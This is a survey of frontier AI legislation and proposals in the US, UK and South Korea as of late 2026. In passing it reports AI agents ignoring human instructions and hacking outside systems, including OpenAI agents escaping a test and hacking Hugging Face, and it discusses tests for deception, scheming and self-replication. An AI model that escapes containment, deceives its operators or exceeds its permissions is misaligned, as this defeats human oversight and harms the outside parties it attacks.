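A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers could examine whether AI agents deceive their operators. The aide left penalties to later negotiations but said they could be civil or criminal. The plan might become more than one bill.

Earlier in 2026, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would write NIST's AI center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. She moved to mandatory standards later that year, after incidents that summer in which AI agents ignored human instructions and hacked outside systems.

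### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed mandatory government testing a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy for developers whose systems cross a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department also runs the national laboratories that Cantwell wanted to involve.

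The tests, some of which could be classified, would include adversarial ones, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Developers could not deploy a covered system without complying with the program, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. The ban on deployment therefore seems to apply to developers that avoid the tests rather than to models that do badly in them.

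The bill defers the decision about what to do with dangerous models. The text on congress.wiki calls for a plan that uses the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The plan would have to analyze behavior such as self-replication and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims.

The framework laws start with a developer's own account of its risks and then try to verify it. Hawley and Blumenthal would instead have the government collect its own evidence first. Their approach avoids relying on a company's choice of tests, but tests alone reveal little about how a company protects its model weights or who inside it can stop a release, both of which frameworks cover.

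### The SAFE AI Act outline

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. It is the closest to the state laws of the new plans by members of Congress. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent, with civil penalties for violations. Maloy said the bill would also have outsiders check the companies' work.

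The government would get "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Much will depend on how the bill defines that danger, just as much depends on how the FRONTIER Act defines "imminent".

Jacobs described the proposal as a floor, and Trahan proposed the same for the FRONTIER Act that day. Maloy's support is notable because the White House had opposed a framework bill in Utah nine months earlier, and Maloy said the federal bill would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and coordinating with the relevant committees. The FRONTIER Act is well ahead in the legislative process, with a full text already sent to committee.

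### The case for lighter rules

Two days after Cantwell released the plan, Londono responded by arguing for a single preemptive law, saying that a patchwork of rules had proved costly and self-defeating for other digital technologies. Cruz also wants a federal standard to deal with the patchwork, but with a role for "independent judges" of AI safety.

Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, notes that states, companies and the White House were all pursuing separate efforts. This is an argument for uniform rules, but they need not be light, and Cantwell proposes strict federal oversight. Cruz has favored a lighter approach. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* describes an earlier Cruz plan as "light-touch". That plan's first bill, the SANDBOX Act, aimed to simplify regulation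 for AI developers.

Trump's argument that existing powers are enough is a more direct objection to new legislation. But ARI's blueprint says the administration was already regularly blocking frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. If so, developers already face government control without knowing how to satisfy it, and a statute with published standards and court review could make that control more predictable.

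### After the November elections

After the November 3 elections, Congress had little time left to act on any of these plans. Cruz had said a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the elections and the start of the new Congress in January. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill will lapse at the end of that session unless it passes.

The elections also determine who sets the Commerce Committee's agenda from January, because the majority party chairs every Senate committee. Before the vote, Roll Call noted that Cantwell could return as chair if Democrats won the Senate, and that the October plan could then shape the debate. A Democratic chair could schedule a vote on mandatory audits, which Cruz might never do. But a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could still veto it.

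## Federal bills and blueprints written by AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written plans for a federal frontier AI law. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national standard and add compulsory government testing. Anthropic proposed published safety frameworks in 2025, and in June 2026 it called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. It then circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have made that power hard to use. Politico published the text on October 16, and within days Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. Both companies want Congress to override some state laws, and critics suspect that they are offering weak federal rules to get rid of stronger state ones.

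### Anthropic's transparency proposal of 2025

Anthropic published its first proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), on July 7, 2025, when no US state had a framework law in force. It called for the largest developers to write a "secure development framework", another name for a safety framework, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from models that act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. Each developer would publish its framework, certify that it was complying, and release a system card with each model summarizing the tests and their results. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who exposed the lie.

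The proposal barely specified how good a framework had to be. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would do harm because testing methods go out of date within months. It noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar documents, and that a law would stop companies from withdrawing them later. Preventing withdrawal is a good reason for a light law, since a company is most likely to regret a voluntary promise when its models become dangerous enough to make the promise expensive to keep.

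Anthropic suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California chose a higher revenue threshold, $500 million, that September. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic presented its proposal again as a model for federal legislation that would make the rules consistent across the country.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

By June 10, 2026, Anthropic no longer thought disclosure was enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the pace of AI progress as the reason. One of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year, including some in every major operating system and browser.

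Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing figure is the EU's, not the states'. Covered developers would have to

- publish and follow a safety framework that describes their tests and mitigations and names the officer responsible for it,
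- certify their compliance to a government agency every year,
- publish a risk report at least every six months,
- publish a system card for any general release that is more capable, or less well protected, than earlier ones,
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days,
- protect their whole development environment against theft and insiders, and
- engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the risk report.

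The risk report is the most ambitious item. It would cover unreleased models if they were substantially riskier than the released ones, and it would have to let outsiders reach "a similar overall conclusion" about the risk as someone with all the developer's information would. A month later, Representative Cusack's amendment in the Massachusetts House contained nearly the same test, along with the responsible officer and the yearly certification. Anthropic's text therefore probably influenced at least one of the strictest state proposals.

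Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and have access to the developer's most capable models. They could publish their disagreements, and the developer usually could not restrict what they wrote except to protect confidential information. Anthropic also anticipated that companies would shop around for lenient evaluators. Its suggested remedies included licensing, government ratings, pooled funding, and assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random.

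On the power to block models, the company offered a menu. An agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer had not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place.

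The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court for these remedies, and could forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. Anthropic said legislators could combine the remedies and safeguards as they liked, so a law based on its proposal could create a fairly strong regulator or a rather weak one.

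Anthropic was firmer about preemption, arguing that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, in Anthropic's view, the federal law should replace only state rules on the same specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and people should still be able to sue under state law.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting, which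 are further reasons to examine its motives. But the revenue and spending thresholds would exempt small competitors, and the heaviest costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

### OpenAI's reverse federalism

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* came out on June 2, eight days before Anthropic's framework. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states work out common rules first and Congress then adopts them nationally. The company wanted to build the national standard from SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker had not yet signed. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, explain why any remaining risk was acceptable, hire an outside auditor every year, report incidents, secure their model weights and protect whistleblowers. In return, Congress would preempt state laws that address "the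 same frontier safety risks".

The blueprint also rejects blanket protection from liability. This may be compatible with OpenAI's support in April for Illinois's SB 3444, because that bill's liability shield was conditional. But the blueprint's wording suggests less enthusiasm for protecting companies from liability in exchange for meeting conditions.

OpenAI's main proposed addition to the state laws is a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before the most capable models are released. CAISI would recommend mitigations but could not approve or block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who found this reasonable. Ball thought that testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified methods, was the way to keep the process from becoming a licensing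 regime.

Mowshowitz expected that if CAISI found a model too dangerous to release and the result was alarming enough, national security officials would act even without a specific power to do so, and the big developers would cooperate. That is plausible for a model that plainly helps people build weapons, but many results will be more ambiguous. A developer facing strong competition could then read CAISI's advice, release the model anyway, and still comply with the law.

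*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is the most detailed critique. Its author, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined what each clause of the blueprint would need in order to work. Many clauses depend on things that do not exist yet, such as an agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all use the term. Khan compares the reporting duty with a law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report under that law.

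Khan thinks the duty to publish a framework is the part Congress could put into effect soonest, because templates already exist in the state laws, the EU's code of practice and the companies' own documents. Under the blueprint, though, a developer would write both the framework and the report and decide what to redact. The annual audit would check whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete or the redactions were justified. Khan suggests giving a regulator a confidential full version, which the FRONTIER Act later did for frameworks.

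The timing is a bigger problem. CAISI would need years to develop its tests, so immediate preemption would leave the same gap that the FRONTIER Act risks, but for longer. Khan also expects litigation over which state laws address "the same frontier safety risks". That phrase is vague, and a developer could argue that it covers a state whistleblower law or a chatbot rule that mentions loss of control.

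Mowshowitz called the blueprint a serious starting point but worried that Congress would weaken it. The state laws were already compromises, and each new round of bargaining could weaken them further. Fines of a million dollars would not force compliance, and a president could decline to enforce the law or enforce it selectively. Mowshowitz also asked whether the political action committees that OpenAI supports would adopt the blueprint's position. A company can publish a moderate plan while groups it funds campaign against candidates who want to pass one.

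In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), urges states to copy one another in the meantime. Lehane considers the essential elements to be a documented framework with public risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane warns against "policy creep" beyond these and argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified systems. This helps explain why OpenAI accepted the Illinois law but objected to the stricter Massachusetts proposal. Lehane also gives the Obernolte-Trahan draft qualified praise, calling many of its provisions worthy of support.

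### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Congressional offices wanted to know how Anthropic's framework would look as a bill, so the company gave draft text to a few of them. It confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language. This suggests the draft was meant to keep the basic duties to publish and follow a safety framework. It would also set rules for developers' security, for models that escape containment and for the risks of automated AI research. Outside evaluators would assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk.

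According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

The report would not stop the model. To do that, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show that

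- the risk was both foreseeable and imminent,
- it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and
- it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

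Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by Hashim, objects that the judge would have no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass casualties would hardly ignore that harm. In a close case, however, the developer's lawyers could cite the statute when describing their client's losses, while the government's lawyers would have no similar clause about the harm from the model.

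The word "imminent" could matter more. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen and that its safeguards are easy to get around, but nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. The developer could argue that the danger, though foreseeable, is not imminent, and the government might have to wait for evidence of a plot before it could win in court.

The preemption clause would displace state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, including the central parts of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. State laws on child safety and civil rights would remain. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

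### How the draft differs from the FRONTIER Act

Critics mostly compared Anthropic's text with the FRONTIER Act, which had been before the House since July.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a federal license |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, on the Commerce Department's petition | The secretary of commerce, with court review afterwards |
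| Danger required | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe of three kinds | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| Court's attitude to the government's view | No deference | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful |
| Federal standards | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model | An under secretary must set minimum contents for frameworks |
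| State rules displaced | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, plus state orders suspending models | Disclosure, outside checks and incident reports |
| Security, escaped models and automated AI research | Stronger | Weaker |

The last row shows where Anthropic's draft is stricter. Hashim, whose article is otherwise scathing, considers the draft's security protocols and its ways of handling containment failures and automated research real improvements. They would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which does not require a framework to cover the risks of internal use. Much automated AI research will happen inside companies, with unreleased models.

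The FRONTIER Act is much stronger on emergencies than Anthropic's draft, mainly because it lets the secretary act before a judge has ruled. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the Commerce Department had prepared a case and persuaded a judge. The two texts differ little in how large a catastrophe must be, since both use figures close to California's.

The lack of federal standards may be the draft's worst weakness in the long run. If tests improved or evaluators became careless, only Congress, and no longer the states, could raise the requirements in the areas the bill covered. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI argues that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. A fixed system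 seems an especially odd proposal from Anthropic, which argued in June that legislation was needed because AI was moving too fast for the old rules.

### Weak federal rules for strong state ones?

Critics say the companies want a national law mainly for its preemption clause. A modest federal law would change little for them, since they already publish frameworks, and would protect them from whatever states did next. Hashim thinks the October draft could prevent stronger regulation just as stricter state laws were about to arrive. In July, for example, the Massachusetts Senate passed Senator Michael Rush's amendment requiring independent model testing, which a preemption clause of this kind would probably block.

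Decent evidence supports the charge in Anthropic's case, because its draft failed the company's own test. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should preempt state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework. The framework proposed standards for evaluators and action to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluators, but the draft included neither. The draft also used the most cautious options from the menu of blocking powers and added an imminence requirement.

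But Anthropic supported the state laws, and its June framework asks for more than any of them requires, so its record is not simply one of avoiding regulation. If it cared only about preemption, it would not have published a detailed standard by which to judge its own bill. OpenAI's position is more consistent, but its blueprint would preempt state laws without requiring the federal law to be stronger, and its preemption wording is broader than the list in Anthropic's draft.

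Another possible explanation is fear of the government. In June, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after capricious treatment by the executive branch. Such a company would want a judge who owes officials no deference. But the same rule would also protect reckless developers, and a law has to account for them too.

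Bullock, Calvin and Purser had all praised or preferred the FRONTIER Act in July, so they were likely to dislike a weaker alternative. But their specific objections to the draft are convincing, and Anthropic conceded some of them.

### Anthropic's reply

Cimino answered the critics on X over the weekend after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

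Cimino said Anthropic still believed that Congress should override state laws only with a very strong federal standard. Cimino called the draft's preemption wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino pointed out that the draft already preserved state whistleblower laws and common-law liability, and that it resolved ambiguities in favor of the states. Cimino added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

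If the promised change allowed states to license evaluators, it would be substantial, because developers would have to satisfy the strictest large state. By itself, it would not let the Commerce Department set standards, nor would it make a dangerous model easier to stop.

Cimino defended the role of the courts by comparing it with how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model was large enough to need safeguards against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used it. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that because frontier AI could also cause irreversible harm, the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case. Mowshowitz acknowledged the danger of abuse and preferred a formal procedure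 with a quick court challenge, rather than the improvised one the government had used against Anthropic.

The two sides also disagree about how the draft would affect existing powers. Calvin thinks it would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. Cimino said the new power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security authorities. Both could be right, because the draft might close off state courts while leaving the executive branch its current powers. But Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, which is hard to reconcile with Cimino's assurance unless the final text includes an explicit exception.

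Cimino noted that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law and said it was probably time to reconsider them. Cimino also said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Some ideas, including those in an essay on pacing frontier development by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, were too new for the company to have turned them into legislative language. Mowshowitz was unconvinced and thought the draft conceded too much, even as an opening offer.

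Amodei tried again on November 30 with an essay that set out five principles for legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will take control of the House and Senate in January, which could improve a bill's prospects even if the White House remains unenthusiastic. Amodei's proposals have so far been coldly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

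## The United Kingdom's promised frontier AI bill

The British government promised a law for developers of the most powerful AI models in July 2024, 14 months before California enacted SB 53. No bill had appeared by early December 2026. Two parliamentary committees called for legislation that autumn, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on common principles first. The business secretary has also argued that the country could lose access to the best models if it passed such a law.

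### The promise and its first two years

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Rough (2026). After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 17, which set out the new government's planned laws, was more cautious. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on these developers, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. This wording set no date and did not specify the requirements.

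Ministers later indicated that the bill would make developers' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and establish the AI Security Institute in law. The institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangerous capabilities before and after release, but only if developers cooperate. A statute could have given it a legal right to test models.

The bill would have gone further than California's law if it had enforced the promise companies made in Seoul to hold back models that were too risky. But ministers never published its text, so it is impossible to say whether they meant it to enforce that promise.

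In 2025 ministers began to talk about introducing a broader bill, which might also cover AI developers' use of copyrighted works, in a later session of Parliament. That bill has not appeared in the 2026–27 session either. On May 20, 2026, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons where the government's AI bill was, according to Westminster Brief's record.

Rough explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used this power by October. It seems a poor basis for rules on weapons or loss of control because it is aimed mainly at illegal content.

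Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the technology department. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend Cabinet. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

### Ministers' answers after the Hugging Face attack

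The new government soon faced questions about whether voluntary commitments were enough. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the government was considering new statutory duties (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

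Ministers did not commit to a bill. Narayan (2026) told another committee chair on September 23 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, Lord Wood said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, with targeted action where necessary.

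Regulation at the point of use works reasonably well for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, because a financial regulator already supervises the bank. But it doesn't cover the main subjects of a safety framework. The OpenAI agents escaped during an internal evaluation, before any customer was involved, and a thief can steal model weights before a product exists.

### Lord Holmes's bill and a proposed ban

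Individual legislators have introduced their own bills, which rarely become law without government support. The best known comes from Lord Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer. It would create a central AI authority, write general principles such as safety, transparency and fairness into law, and require companies that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible officer. It would not require developers to write safety frameworks. His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) argues that a lack of clarity about AI safety and too little transparency and public participation are damaging public trust.

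Other peers discussed the idea on June 4, in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026). One wanted a cross-party committee of both Houses to take evidence on the proposals before a bill went forward. Another preferred a short law that would make existing regulators adopt a set of principles, and warned against repeating the slow progress of the Online Safety Act. Neither suggestion was specific to frontier developers.

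The Labour MP Alex Sobel went much further in September with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI. The government did not think a ban was the right approach but left open narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). At an event in Parliament the day before Sobel presented the bill, speakers asked for licensing of advanced AI and a statutory footing for the AI Security Institute (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). Ministers had once planned to put the institute on a statutory footing themselves.

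### The human rights committee's call for a bill

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses. The committee opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025, received over 70 written submissions and heard from technology companies, regulators and the AI minister, among others, in ten evidence sessions. In its report of September 14, 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee found that developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems.

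The committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power. The committee made 20 formal recommendations. Its main proposals for a bill were

- duties that increase with the risk of an AI system or model,
- bans on uses such as subliminal techniques and the inference of emotions,
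- a ban on very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control,
- prior approval for other systems that pose a high risk to human rights,
- due diligence by everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system,
- transparency throughout an AI system's life, and
- a single independent regulator that could write codes of practice and punish violations.

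The committee also wanted the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the UK has signed but not ratified, according to Rijo.

The recommendations mostly concern discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and a published safety framework is not among the main proposals. The due diligence duty comes closest to requiring one, because a developer would probably need a written procedure to show that it had complied. The ban on very powerful systems is far stricter than anything in California's law, but the regulator would need evidence from developers to judge which systems were dangerous enough to ban, and a good framework produces much of that evidence.

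The government responded on November 20, six days after its two-month deadline. It emphasized the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is a weak answer to the committee, which had objected that those regulators could not test or stop a model before release.

### Ten gaps, and how many California's law would close

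On November 18, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report much closer to the concerns of the American frontier laws. It says the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, identified ten gaps. A British government that wanted a light, quick law could copy SB 53.

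| Gap in the UK | What California's SB 53 does about it |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Defines catastrophic risk but lets developers set their own thresholds |
| Legal power to get access to models | Nothing |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Frameworks must cover internal use, and the state gets regular summaries |
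| Safety evidence before release | Large developers summarize risk assessments when they release a model |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Reports within 15 days |
| Power to stop a release | Nothing |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing model weights | No special rules |
| Liability and redress | Only the attorney general can sue |
| Whistleblower protection | Protects safety staff and requires an anonymous channel at large developers |

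A British copy of SB 53 would largely close the gaps on incident reporting and whistleblowers, and narrow several others. It would not address the government's access to a model or its power to stop a release, the two gaps that matter most in an emergency.

Beyond disclosure, the committee proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the duty of care in the US Senate talks. It also proposes targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It argues that none of these would be enough alone and asks the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. This is sensible, but a much bigger project than the bill Labour promised for a handful of companies.

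### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On November 30, Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He quoted a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent the day before, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

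Burnham will use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
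4. AI is a force for good, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third overlap with the reporting and outside checks in frontier AI laws. None of the four explicitly requires a developer to write or follow a safety framework, although an expert checking how a company manages risk would need to know what the company had promised. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the AI companies.

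Under the plan, the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, share its expertise with other countries and help companies with independent evaluations. But Burnham was offering developers the institute's help, not giving it a legal right to inspect their models.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether companies would go along with the four principles. Burnham replied that leading developers, including Anthropic, had told him they were worried about the lack of guardrails. That is encouraging, but companies can want guardrails in general and still withhold information.

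Burnham indicated that international principles should come before national legislation when asked about a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter. The government has set no timetable for a bill. It aims to agree the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, more than three years after the King's Speech. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start applying safeguards sooner.

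The government has one related bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centers and other companies it covers to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Ministers could also use it to add requirements later, but Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully address the problems of AI.

### Why no bill has appeared

Copyright is the weakest of the usual explanations. The copyright dispute gave ministers a reason to prefer a broader and slower bill in 2025, but they could have left copyright out of a law on catastrophic risk, as California did. Ministers' main public arguments in late 2026 were about international agreement and access to models.

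Concern about economic growth is a more plausible explanation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says the government has focused on AI's benefits for growth. That could explain resistance to rules for every business that uses AI, such as those Lord Holmes proposes, but a framework duty for a few very large developers would cost the wider economy little. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, however, cites an estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argues that the country will get the full benefit only if people trust the technology.

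Relations with Washington probably matter too. President Trump returned to office six months after the King's Speech, and the White House later opposed even Utah's modest framework bill. But at the United Nations in September, Prime Minister Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Calling for principles carries less risk of American retaliation than fining American companies.

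Britain's testing also depends on voluntary access to developers' models. In its early months, the institute could not test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the 2023 AI summit, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, then reversed the request by October, according to a Telegraph story summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A minister could conclude that Britain should avoid provoking Washington, but the episode also shows that Britain could easily lose voluntary access even if it passes no law.

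In a BBC interview on December 6, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said it would be "counterproductive" if regulation made Britain lose access to frontier models, which companies develop first in the United States and then in China. He also said that no single country could solve the problem with its own law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes the interview as a rejection of compulsory independent testing.

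Reynolds's objection has some force against a statutory testing role for the AI Security Institute, one of the two measures that ministers had in mind after the 2024 King's Speech, because a developer might delay a British launch rather than hand over an unreleased model. It has much less force against the other measure, making the companies' own commitments binding. The largest American developers already have a duty in California to publish and follow a framework, and they still sell their models there and in the EU, where the rules are broader.

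## Binding safety duties without published frameworks in South Korea and China

South Korea and China both impose legal safety duties on AI developers, but the resulting documents go to the government, not the public, and neither country requires developers to publish a safety framework. Since January 22, 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks and send the results to the science ministry. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before they offer many AI services to the public. Both systems are stricter than California's law in one respect, because officials can object to the safety work itself and not only to broken commitments by the developer. South Korea's fines are very small, however, which cancels much of that advantage there.

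### South Korea's safety article

Most of the AI Basic Act promotes the industry. Its articles include support for start-ups, AI clusters and data centers, while the main duties on businesses are in Articles 31 to 36 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). The purpose clause puts human rights and dignity alongside national competitiveness in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

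The act treats powerful models separately from "high-impact" uses of AI, such as loan assessments, medical devices and the operation of nuclear plants. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* distinguishes the safety requirements for frontier models from the transparency duties on generative and high-impact AI. A simple program that scores loan applicants can be high-impact without being subject to the frontier rules.

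Those rules are in Article 32. A covered company must

1. identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI's life cycle,
2. set up a risk management system to monitor safety incidents and respond to them, and
3. submit the results to the minister of science and ICT.

The enforcement decree, which fills in the details of the act, limits the duty to AI that meets all three of its conditions. Its training must have used at least 10^26 computing operations, which is the same as the American threshold and ten times the EU's. It must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

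The third condition is awkward because a developer has to judge how dangerous its model is to find out whether it must assess the danger. California's law instead uses computing power and revenue, which a company can look up.

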